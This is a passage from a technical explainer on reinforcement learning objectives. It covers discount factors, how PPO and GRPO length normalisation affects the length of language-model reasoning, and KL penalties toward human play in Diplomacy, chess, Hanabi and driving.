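which simplifies to γ⁵ > 1/3, or γ above about 0.803. At any higher γ, including 0.99, the discounted agent makes the same choice as an agent that maximises the average reward. *Skiing* has a similar threshold, which depends on the size of the penalty.

As *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) reports, Grand-Clément and Petrik proved in 2023 that a horizon exists beyond which planning further ahead can't improve the policy. That horizon depends on the environment, and no γ below 1 is high enough for every environment. When an agent chooses between one point now and ten points later, the γ above which it prefers to wait gets closer to 1 as the wait gets longer. The guarantee also assumes that the agent finds the exact best policy. Raising γ towards the threshold makes learning harder, so an agent with limited data may do better with a γ below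 it.

Neural networks raise a more basic problem. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that discounting doesn't give a proper objective for tasks that never end when the agent has to approximate its policy or values. If the agent stores a separate entry for every state, one policy can be best from all of them. A neural network uses the same parameters in many states, so a change that improves the discounted return from one state can reduce it from another. One policy may then be better from some states and a second policy better from others, so "the best policy" is undefined until someone decides how much each state matters.

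An obvious choice is to weight each state by how often the agent visits it in the long run. But then the discount stops mattering. Let J be the average of V_γ over the states with those weights. The value of each state is its reward plus γ times the value of the next state, and in the long run the next state has the same distribution as the current one. Averaging both sides therefore gives J = ρ + γJ, or

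J = ρ/(1 − γ)

For any fixed γ, this ranks policies by their average reward alone. The two errands show how much difference the weighting makes. At γ = 0.7, the printer errand looks better from the point of choice, but the mail errand is twice as good on average over the states that each one visits:

| Errand | Average reward per step | Discounted value at the point of choice | Average discounted value over the states visited |
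|---|---|---|---|
| Printer | 1 | 1.44 | 3.33 |
| Mail | 2 | 0.83 | 6.67 |

This objection doesn't apply directly to the robot with the timers. Its episodes have a beginning and an end, so a designer can define the objective as the expected discounted return from the start of the episode. That objective is well defined but gives the later parts of the episode almost no weight.

### A critic that discounts and an actor that does not

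Most implementations of PPO, which trains an actor and a critic as SAC does, don't follow that objective exactly either. To increase the discounted return from the start, the actor should change its parameters in the direction

Σₜ γᵗ · Q_γ(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

averaged over episodes. The last factor is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and Q_γ is the critic's discounted estimate. The factor γᵗ reduces the influence of later steps. At γ = 0.99, step 500 would have less than 1% of the influence of the first step.

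Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021) explain in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* why programmers usually leave γᵗ out. Standard tests with simulated robots last 1,000 steps, but the most common γ, 0.99, gives an effective horizon of only 100. An agent trained with γᵗ would hardly learn how to act late in an episode. Without γᵗ, it learns equally from every part of the episode, but at each step it still looks only about 100 steps ahead.

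*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) proves that this mixed update need not maximise anything, because in general no function has it as its gradient. The paper also constructs tasks in which following the exact update leads the agent towards the worst possible policy.

*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) shows which part of the task reward the update leaves out. Each reward equals the discounted value of the current state minus γ times that of the next, on average. Adding these up over an episode gives the undiscounted return:

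J = average of [ V_γ(s₀) + (1 − γ)·( V_γ(s₁) + V_γ(s₂) + … ) ]

A policy can raise J by increasing the discounted values of the states it visits or by visiting states with higher values. The usual update accounts for only the first effect. When the robot lets a timer run out 300 steps from now, it loses all the states it could have visited after that. The update ignores most of this loss because most of it comes through the second effect. The resulting error has an upper bound proportional to 1 − γ, so it should become small as γ approaches 1.

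In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) studied why the mixture works so well in practice. They trained PPO on simulated robots with five values of γ for the critic, from 0.95 to 1, and left the discount out of the actor's update. The best value was always below 1, and γ = 1 usually reduced the undiscounted return.

They then tried to separate variance from other causes. They changed the critic's target from the whole remaining return to the next reward plus the estimated value of the next state, which varies less. This helped at γ = 1 in four tasks, but lower values of γ still worked better. They also gave the critic extra samples by resetting the simulator and trying several actions from the same state. These samples should have reduced the variance further. They generally did no harm at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 they made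 performance much worse in four of the six tasks. The extra samples rely on the critic's estimates for states it hasn't trained on, so the researchers concluded that a network trained without discounting generalises less well. If so, collecting more data would only partly remove the need for a discount.

Zhang, Laroche and colleagues also built tasks in which the sign of the reward flips after a certain number of steps. Agents with γᵗ in the actor's update earned a higher discounted return on these tasks than agents without it. The researchers had proposed that leaving out γᵗ helps mainly because the network learns useful features from the later steps, but in these tasks it learned from those steps the opposite of what it needed at the start.

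Raising γ to 0.999 to match a 1,000-step test rarely works well, according to Tang and colleagues. They propose estimating the values for a low γ first, then adding corrections to approximate those for a high γ. The first correction treats the low-γ values of later states as if they were rewards and adds them up. Each further correction brings the estimate closer on average but adds noise. When γ goes from 0.99 to 0.999, each correction reduces their bound on the remaining error by only 10%. In a small example where γ went from 0.2 to 0.8, adding more corrections first reduced the error of the sampled estimates, then increased it slightly. The method also improved results with neural networks.

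Engineers can also start with a short horizon and lengthen it as the agent improves. In 2018, OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, which played the video game *Dota 2*. Raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training increased the effective horizon from 500 steps to about 3,300. A typical match lasted around 20,000 steps, so even with the higher γ, a reward for winning was discounted to about 0.25% of its full value at the start of the match. The system also received smaller rewards during the match.

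Training without a discount has since gained firmer theoretical support. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a formula for the actor's update at γ = 1 when the policy gives every action a nonzero probability. Language models meet this condition, and engineers often train them without a discount, although adding one can change the length of their answers.

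## Discounting and answer length in language models

When a language model answers a mathematics question, each token is an action, and the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. A program then checks the final answer and gives a single reward, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without a discount, the expected return is the probability of a correct answer, and a correct answer earns the same return whether it takes 100 tokens or 10,000.

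A discount puts a price on length. At γ = 0.99, a single final reward has these discounted values:

| Final reward | After 100 steps | After 200 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.00004 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.37 | −0.13 | −0.00004 |

Discounting gives rewards and penalties less weight the later they come, as with the penalty for missed gates in *Skiing*. If the designer scores failure as −1, a model trained with discounting therefore gains by lengthening an answer that is bound to fail, but it gains nothing by doing so if failure scores 0.

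The same goes for questions the model might get right. Suppose it has a 40% chance of being correct, and the rewards are +1 and −1. Answering at once has an expected value of −0.2, and writing 100 tokens of filler first raises this to −0.07. With a 60% chance, the filler lowers the expected value from 0.2 to 0.07. The best policy for this objective therefore adds filler before answers that are probably wrong and gives answers that are probably right as soon as it can. If the rewards are 1 and 0 instead, filler never raises the expected value.

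### A discount that shortens reasoning

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which costs time and computing power. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used a discount to make that working shorter. Their models maximise the average of

γᴷ·c + f

minus a KL penalty. Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, f is a reward for using the right format, and K is the number of reasoning tokens. The reference policy in the penalty is a recent copy of the model, which the researchers refresh during training so that the model can't suddenly learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

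The discount does not apply to the format reward, the tags around the reasoning or the final answer. Discounting the whole response instead lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes dropped tags that the checking program needed, or left zeros off long numbers.

To justify the discount, they use Blackwell optimality, the property from the previous section of being best for every γ close enough to 1. If p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average number of reasoning tokens in the correct ones, the discounted reward for correctness is approximately

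p·( 1 − (1 − γ)·L )

when γ is close to 1. Accuracy then decides between policies, and length only breaks ties. A Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest accuracy available and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers.

The discount factor γ may need to be very close to 1 to keep discounting from favouring a shorter but less accurate policy. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time after 500 reasoning tokens, and another is right 88% of the time after 300. The more accurate policy has the higher discounted return only if γ is above about 0.9999. At γ = 0.999, its return is 0.55, compared with 0.65 for the other policy. Ayoub and colleagues prove a general upper bound on this threshold, but for a language model the bound is far too close to 1 to help in choosing γ. In practice, they lowered γ until accuracy in training began to fall below that of an undiscounted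 run.

They trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, with and without the discount. These are some of the results:

| Model and test | Accuracy without discount | Accuracy with discount | Tokens without discount | Tokens with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
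| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, OlympiadBench | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

The answers became 13% to 37% shorter in these rows, and accuracy mostly stayed within about a point. This is partly because the researchers reported, for each model and dataset, the γ that gave the shortest answers among the values that at least matched the undiscounted run's accuracy in training. Phi-4's 10-point gain on AMC 2023 is weak evidence that brevity improves reasoning, since the test has only 40 questions. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, lower values of γ kept shortening the answers but could reduce accuracy.

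Both versions used the same learning algorithm, but the discounted one gives shorter answers because its stated objective gives more reward for reaching a correct answer sooner. Someone who knew only the accuracy score would see nothing suboptimal, and the designers wanted the shorter answers.

Ayoub and colleagues treat a small per-token penalty as equivalent to a discount, but this holds only for correct answers, when γ is close to 1. Under a discount, a wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, but the penalty gives longer wrong answers lower scores. A model that is likely to fail would then score best by stopping immediately.

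### Generalised advantage estimation

Answer length can also change without discounting (γ = 1). *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) argues that in this case PPO favours longer answers when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. The argument depends on how PPO divides the credit for a result among the tokens.

PPO makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive. It estimates the advantage from the critic's value V(s), here a prediction of the final reward from the text so far. After each token, the prediction error is

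δₜ = rₜ + γ·V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

*Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) adds up the errors from that token onwards, with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ·δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²·δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ = 1 and γ = 1, the sum is the final reward minus V(sₜ), which varies a lot from one answer to the next. A lower λ reduces this variation by relying more on the critic. With λ = 0.95 and γ still 1, a surprise at the end of the answer is weighted by 36% in the sum for the token 20 steps earlier, and by 0.6% for the token 100 steps earlier.

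λ doesn't change the objective, although it looks like a discount. If the critic's predictions are exactly right, the later errors average zero and the estimated advantage is correct on average for every λ. Its value therefore affects the average update only to the extent that the critic is wrong.

### Does PPO prefer long failures?

Let R be the final surprise, meaning the reward minus the critic's prediction just before the last token. Fatemi and colleagues show that, for an answer of T tokens, the average loss is roughly proportional to

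−R / ( T·(1 − λ) )

plus an error term. The loss is the quantity that PPO's optimiser reduces. With λ = 0.95 and R = −0.5, the formula gives 0.01 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. With a positive R the loss is negative, and it is lowest for short answers. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours long answers when it fails and short ones when it succeeds.

That doesn't follow from the loss values alone. The loss is a surrogate that engineers design so that its gradient improves the policy. The answers in a batch already have fixed lengths, and the optimiser can only change the probabilities of their tokens. Suppose the first token commits the model either to a plan that fails after 1,000 tokens or to one that fails after 10,000, with no choices after that. The second plan has a tenth of the loss. But the first token is the only choice the update could change,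 and there the final surprise has a weight of less than 10⁻²², so the update has practically no effect on that choice.

The T in the formula also comes from the code rather than from PPO itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that PPO's objective sums the terms over all tokens, while the five open-source versions they checked divide by the answer's length. If the code used the sum, the main term would be −R/(1 − λ) for any long answer.

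The theorem's bound on the error term doesn't shrink as answers get longer, so it allows the error to outweigh the main term. But most of the critic's errors cancel when added, because each prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. This leaves a loss of about −(r − V(s₀))/(T·(1 − λ)), where V(s₀) is the critic's prediction before the answer starts. If the critic has learned that a problem is hopeless, V(s₀) equals r and the loss is close to zero.

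PPO can still lengthen failed answers. Suppose a model can finish in 10 more tokens or in 20, both endings are wrong and earn −0.5, and the critic wrongly predicts 0 throughout. At λ = 0.95, the first token has an advantage of −0.5 × 0.95⁹ = −0.32 in the short ending and −0.5 × 0.95¹⁹ = −0.19 in the long one, so the update moves probability towards the long ending. Both advantages would be zero with an accurate critic. With λ = 1, both would be −0.5, and their updates would cancel on average if the code summed the loss over tokens without dividing by length.

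So the conclusion can hold, but only if the critic overestimates the return from failure. Fatemi and colleagues give a reason to expect this. The critic's estimates start near zero, and a penalty on changing them limits how far they move, so they tend to stay between zero and the true reward.

### Four unsolvable problems and eight solvable ones

In their first experiment, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its larger reasoning model R1. They used four olympiad problems that the model had attempted many times and never solved, so every answer earned a reward of −0.5. As training went on, the answers grew longer and the loss fell.

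The researchers take this correlation as direct evidence that reducing the loss made the answers longer. But the code divides the loss by length, so the loss would fall whenever the answers grew, whatever the cause. The growth itself is better evidence, because every answer earned the same reward and γ was 1. The task reward therefore did not favour longer answers, which suggests that the update caused the growth. Giving every answer a reward of +0.5 instead would test this. All policies would still earn the same return, but the answers should shrink if the critic and λ cause the effect.

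They then trained models on eight problems from the MATH dataset that a model can sometimes solve. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −0.5, and an answer without a final result in a box −1. The smaller model changed as follows:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
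| AMC 2023 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 7,847 | 2,936 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% | 53.1% | 2,597 | 821 |

Average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%, but only because of MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell slightly on all three mathematics tests, and the same happened with a 7-billion-parameter model. Cutting answer length by more than half may be worth losing one to three points of accuracy, but the mathematics results don't show that shorter answers are more accurate.

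The objective explains at least some of this shortening. Before the extra training, the smaller model's correct answers on MATH-500 averaged about 3,500 tokens and its wrong ones about 11,500. Question difficulty may not fully explain this gap, because Song and Zheng (2025) found in *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that correct answers were usually shorter even among attempts at the same question. If long attempts fail more often, training for accuracy alone makes them rarer. The 20,000-token limit adds to this effect, since an answer cut off before its boxed result earns −1.

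Fatemi and colleagues also ran PPO with λ = 1 on four solvable problems. The answers still became shorter, though it took many more training steps. A λ below 1 may therefore have sped up the shortening, but it wasn't necessary. On the unsolvable problems, by contrast, the update probably caused the extra length, since every answer received the same task reward.

### Dividing by the length of the answer

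The division by T matters more directly in GRPO, which compares the answers in a group instead of using a critic. If an answer earns r, every token in it gets the advantage

Â = (r − mean) / (standard deviation)

where the mean and standard deviation come from the rewards of the whole group. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65, and each wrong answer has −0.38. Standard GRPO then averages over the tokens in each answer, so a token in an answer of T tokens influences the update with weight Â/T.

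Liu and colleagues show that this biases training toward shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. A correct answer gets more reinforcement per token if it is short, and a wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token if it is long.

Unlike the argument from loss values, this one concerns the gradient. Leave out the standard deviation, and treat the group mean as a fixed number b. The gradient of the average of any score is the average of that score times ∇ log π, where π is the probability of the whole answer. Dividing each answer's update by its length therefore gives exactly the gradient of the average of

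(r − b) / T

With b = 0.5, a wrong answer scores −0.001 at 500 tokens and −0.0001 at 5,000. The penalty shrinks as the answer gets longer, much as a discounted penalty shrinks when the model postpones it. Subtracting b normally doesn't change which policy is best. But when the code also divides by length, subtracting b turns a reward of 0 into a penalty that the model can reduce by writing more. The update therefore follows an objective that the designers never stated and that changes as accuracy changes b.

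Their alternative, *Dr. GRPO*, leaves out the standard deviation and the division by each answer's length. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B and rewards of 1 and 0, answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept growing after the improvement slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO limited the growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the tests, with similar accuracy. Many people had taken the growing answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, as a sign of developing reasoning skill. The comparison suggests that some growth helps the model earn reward and some comes from the division by length.

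Fatemi and colleagues object that the sum over tokens grows with the answer's length, T, so dividing by T needn't favour long failed answers. That is true of the loss value, but the influence of a single token that determines whether the answer stops or continues is still divided by T. They instead prove that when the advantage is negative, lowering the probability of the end-of-text token reduces the loss. The same holds for every other token in a failed answer, including those that continued it past an earlier stopping point, so the proof doesn't identify an effect specific to length. Their explanation of why GRPO favours the shorter of two correct answers relies on the same division by T that Liu and colleagues criticise.

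The bias appears only when a group contains both right and wrong answers, because equal rewards give every answer zero advantage. When Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on four olympiad problems it couldn't solve, its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They attribute this to the KL term. PPO had made the answers to such problems longer.

Other researchers have found the same bias but disagree about how much it matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two simpler training methods and found that a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote more than one trained only on right answers. This fits the claim that failures drive the growth. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), correct and incorrect answers roughly balance in GRPO's updates, so the bias has little effect there but a larger one in GSPO, a variant that compares the probabilities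 of whole answers. That is hard to reconcile with the continued growth in Liu and colleagues' run. However, Dr. GRPO also removes the standard deviation, so the run doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) found that removing the bias didn't change the overall pattern of its accuracy results.

*VL Norm* (2025) shows that removing the division, as Dr. GRPO does, makes updates noisier relative to their size than GRPO's, assuming that the variance of an answer's gradient grows in proportion to its length. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, but *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that this gives more weight to either the right or the wrong answers, whichever are longer.

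Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a deliberate preference for short answers. Suppose all eight answers to a question are correct, four with 200 reasoning tokens and four with 300, and the discount is mild, at γ = 0.9999. The discounted rewards are 0.980 and 0.970. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if half the answers had been wrong. In Ayoub and colleagues' method, which uses GRPO, the discount gives shorter answers a higher reward, but the GRPO update largely determines how strongly training favours them.

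Song and Zheng add a reward for using fewer tokens to the objective, but only when every sampled answer to a question is correct. Wrong answers therefore never earn this reward, and the model has no reason to trade accuracy for brevity on questions it sometimes gets wrong.

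## The Diplomacy player held close to human play

If an agent's value estimates are correct, a KL penalty can lower its task reward but never raise it. In the board game *Diplomacy*, however, a small penalty for departing from human play has raised agents' scores, apparently because their estimates were wrong about the other players.

*Diplomacy* has seven players competing for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Each starts with three or four units, and the first to control 18 centres wins. On every turn, the players secretly write an order for each of their units, then reveal them all at once. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit's order or help carry an army across water. In the *no-press* version, the players can't talk to each other. If the game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum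 of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players therefore average 1/7, or 14.3%.

An attack usually needs support, and a support order works only if it exactly matches the order it supports. Suppose two allies want to take a region that both border. Either one can move in while the other supports, but if both move or both support, the attack fails. The best order depends on which plan the ally expects. Groups of players can settle on different habits, each of which works well within its own group.

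### An agent that learned without human games

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained DORA, an agent that learned by playing against copies of itself, without human data. They tested it against SearchBot, an earlier agent that plans with neural networks trained on human games. In each test, one agent faced six copies of another.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's average score |
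|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored low among SearchBots, but SearchBot did far worse among DORAs, so general weakness can't explain DORA's score. The two DORAs, trained separately by the same method, also did badly against each other. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that each training run converged on its own way of playing.

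DORA's estimate for a move is an average over the orders it predicts for everyone else:

Q(a) = average of V(next position) over the other players' predicted orders

V is the expected score from the next position onwards. Both the predictions and V come from self-play, so they can be accurate when DORA plays copies of itself but wrong when it plays people.

In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA needed no human data. It played 26 games against top human players and averaged 78% after a correction for luck.

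### How piKL picks a move

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, a method that keeps the search for a good move close to human play. It uses two neural networks trained on human games. One, the imitation policy μ, gives the probability that a person would make each move, where a move is a full set of orders for one player's units. The other, the value network, estimates the score each combination of moves leads to.

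On every turn, the search takes up to 30 likely moves for each player from the imitation policy and then simulates the turn 512 times. In each simulation, every player draws a move, and the search updates Q(a), the average value of each candidate against the moves that the others have drawn so far. The probability of drawing a move is proportional to

exp( (Q(a) + β·log μ(a)) / (κ + β) )

As the search goes on, κ shrinks towards zero and the rule approaches μ(a)·exp(Q(a)/β), the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. The agent then plays according to its average probabilities over all the simulations. With β = 0, piKL becomes Hedge, a standard search method that doesn't use the imitation probabilities once the candidates are listed.

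An invented position shows what the penalty does to the choice:

| Move | Estimated value | Imitation probability | Played at β = 0.1 | Played at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a neighbour | 0.30 | 2% | 3% | 20% |
| Support an ally | 0.28 | 60% | 72% | 80% |
| Hold | 0.22 | 38% | 25% | 0.1% |

The attack has the highest estimated value, but the agent usually supports its ally at both settings. It would prefer the attack only if β were below about 0.006. By its own estimates, the agent gives up an average of 0.016 points at β = 0.01 by not always attacking.

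Suppose the attack is worth 0.40 if a third player joins in and 0.15 if not. The estimate of 0.30 is correct only if the third player joins 60% of the time. If people in that position join only 20% of the time, the attack is worth 0.20. An agent that always attacks then averages 0.20, while the agent with β = 0.01 averages 0.26. Its usual move looks weak by its own estimates but earns more in the real game, because the estimates overstate how often the third player joins.

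### Prediction and playing strength

Jacob and colleagues measured how well piKL predicted the orders people gave in 226 games it had not trained on. They also played one piKL agent against six copies of the imitation policy, in 700 games for each value of β.

| Agent | Average score against six imitation players |
|---|---|
| piKL, β = 0.1 | 21.1% |
| piKL, β = 0.01 | 44.2% |
| piKL, β = 0.001 | 52.7% |
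| piKL, β = 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| piKL, β = 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| Hedge, no penalty | 46.5% |

At β = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy, and it scored well above the 14.3% that a seventh imitation player would average. At β = 0.001, it was about 6% more accurate than search without a penalty and scored higher. DORA's first choice matched the human order only 29.1% of the time.

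The best setting beat Hedge by 6.2 points, about two and a half times the standard error of the difference. That is reasonable evidence of a real difference, though picking the best of five settings weakens it. Jacob and colleagues also drew all seven players at random from a pool of eight agents, only some of which played like people. piKL scored 32.9% in this test at β = 0.001, and Hedge scored 31.7% when it took piKL's place in the pool. The standard errors were 0.7 points, so that gap could be chance.

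A penalty of 0.001 hardly restricts the agent's own choice. If people are 30 times as likely to make one move as another, the penalty offsets a gap of only 0.0034 points in estimated value. But the search applies the same penalty to all seven players, so it also changes the moves the agent predicts for the other six, which in turn changes its value estimates. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

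### Diplodocus against people

A later agent, Diplodocus, does separate its model of other players from its own choice. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained it by self-play with piKL as the search method (*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2022). They trained the imitation policy on about 46,000 online games and kept it fixed throughout self-play.

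People differ in how closely they follow common habits, so during a tournament game Diplodocus's search draws a penalty β for each player from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1. It chooses its own move with β = 0.0001, the weakest of the four. On the first turn it uses larger penalties, including 0.01 for its own move, so that its openings vary and resemble those of people.

The researchers tested two versions: Diplodocus-High, trained with a stronger penalty, and Diplodocus-Low, trained with a weaker one. They also entered DORA and BRBot, which had learned the best reply to the imitation policy with no penalty on its own moves.

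In the tournament, 62 people played 200 games, each with six people and one agent. The players knew that one of their opponents was a program but not which one. The organisers paid them by the hour to discourage cheating by collusion. The table shows where the agents ranked by Elo rating among the 43 participants with at least five games. The rating accounts for the strength of opponents and the country each player received.

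| Agent | Rank | Average score, with standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

The best-rated person came second and averaged 25%, but over only 13 games. Bakhtin and colleagues say the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. A contractor's mistake also ended about 80 of the games early. The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is larger, at almost three standard errors.

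Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. One wrote that DORA seemed to misjudge what people were likely to do. As Turkey, for example, it repeatedly played as though Russia would not attack. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent. Two chose Diplodocus-Low, which the third called "very weak".

### Better estimates or more human moves?

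With β = 0.0001, a thirtyfold human preference for a move offsets a gap of only 0.0003 points in estimated value, so after the opening Diplodocus almost always plays a move close to the best by its own estimates. The human data affect its play mainly by shaping those estimates and the list of moves it considers. Someone who judged the same moves by DORA's estimates could easily take some of them for mistakes.

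BRBot's result supports this explanation. BRBot was not penalised for departing from human play, but it had learned what to do when the other players follow human habits. Against people, it scored 10 points more than DORA, a gap of about two standard errors.

BRBot also started from networks trained on human games, which could have given it an advantage over DORA. Bakhtin and colleagues checked this with another agent, DNVI, which started the same way but then trained by self-play without a penalty. It predicted human moves less accurately as training went on, so starting from human play was not enough to keep it close to human play. In a separate contest among programs, DNVI scored 15%, compared with 13% for DORA, 18% for BRBot and 28% to 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

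The large gap between Diplodocus and BRBot in that contest probably has two causes. BRBot learned to exploit blunders by the imitation policy that people rarely make, while Diplodocus trained against players that follow human habits but also respond to the value of their moves. However, five of the eight standard opponents used the same planning method as Diplodocus, which may have favoured it.

With networks trained only by imitation, the agent did about as well using the new search as it did using Hedge. The large improvement came when the networks were also trained with the penalty, so that V's estimates were based on competent, human-like play for the rest of the game.

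An agent can also do well without resembling people closely. One agent in the 2021 study by Bakhtin and colleagues began with human data, trained without a penalty and scored 36.3% against six SearchBots. Jacob and colleagues later found that it predicted only 37.8% of human orders. Overall prediction accuracy doesn't distinguish the habits that matter more for cooperation from those that matter less.

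### When the penalty only costs reward

In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can secure an even result on average without knowing anything about the opponent. An accurate model of human opponents can still help the player exploit their mistakes, but the player doesn't need their cooperation. In such a game, penalising an agent for departing from human play moves it away from the policy that secures the even result.

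Jacob and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If both players use piKL until their policies settle, neither can gain more than

β·log(1/μ_min)

by switching to another policy, where μ_min is the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any available move. The proof works like the one for the entropy bonus: a switch that gains score must raise the penalty by at least as much, and the penalty can't rise by more than this amount. If μ_min is 1%, the limit is 0.46 points at β = 0.1 and 0.005 at β = 0.001.

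Their chess experiment shows the drawback in practice. The imitation policy was Maia1900, a network trained on the games of players rated about 1900. The researchers added a search with an exploration setting that works like β: raising it keeps the chosen moves closer to the imitation policy. Each win rate comes from 1,000 games, with draws counted as half a win.

| Search setting | Human moves predicted | Win rate against imitation alone |
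|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% |

The imitation policy alone predicted 53.2% of moves. Predictions were most accurate at a setting of 2, but the win rate rose each time the setting was lowered. The lowest setting in the table therefore suits an engineer who wants the strongest chess player, but a human-like sparring partner would have to be somewhat weaker. The pattern was the same in Go.

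The penalty can also simply make the agent play worse in *Diplomacy*. At β = 0.1, piKL scored less than half as much as with no penalty, because it copied human errors along with human habits. The reference policy must also suit the other players. SearchBot's score of 1.1% suggests that human habits would be a handicap among six DORAs.

### Partners in Hanabi and other drivers

In *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game, players see each other's cards but not their own and can give only a limited number of hints. A team scores up to 25 points. Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation policy on about 236,000 two-player games and added a search that assumes the partner follows that policy. The values of β are larger than in *Diplomacy* because *Hanabi* scores are larger.

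| β | Score when one player searches | Score when both search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.6 | 20.2 |
| 0.5 | 21.2 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 17.7 | 21.6 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 15.2 |
| Imitation alone | 8.8 | 8.8 |

A player that searches assumes its partner follows the imitation policy. This is true when only one player searches, and the penalty then adds at most 0.6 points. When both search, both depart from that policy, but a mild penalty keeps the departures small enough that the assumption is nearly true, and the score rises by 2.9 points.

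The researchers suggest a different cause for the 0.6-point gain. The search relies on a network that predicts the hidden cards, and its predictions may be less accurate after moves unlike those in its training data. Similarly, in *Diplomacy*, a value network trained on human games may be less accurate in positions people seldom reach. Part of piKL's gain there may therefore come from staying in familiar positions rather than from a better model of the other players.

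*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied Diplodocus's approach to *Hanabi*. It modelled people of different skill levels with a range of β values, then trained a partner for them with a penalty that kept it close to human conventions. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) uses penalised reinforcement learning to build stand-ins for human players, so that researchers can test other agents with them. When three copies of an agent played together, those trained only by imitation scored zero in 70.92% of games, compared with 0.27% for those that also had the reinforcement learning. Imitation alone was a poor model of people here because the agents had learned from limited data and often lost all the team's lives.

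Drivers also rely on each other's habits. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that cars trained by self-play may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people, and uses a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour during training. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), simulated cars trained with and without a penalty for departing from human driving became about equally good at reaching their destinations, so a test of arrivals alone would have missed the difference in how they drove. The cars with the penalty stayed close to human driving, while the others moved steadily further from it as training went on.

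## Language models held close to their reference model

Engineers often fine-tune a language model using a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which of two texts people would prefer. They usually add a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model, which is typically the language model before fine-tuning.

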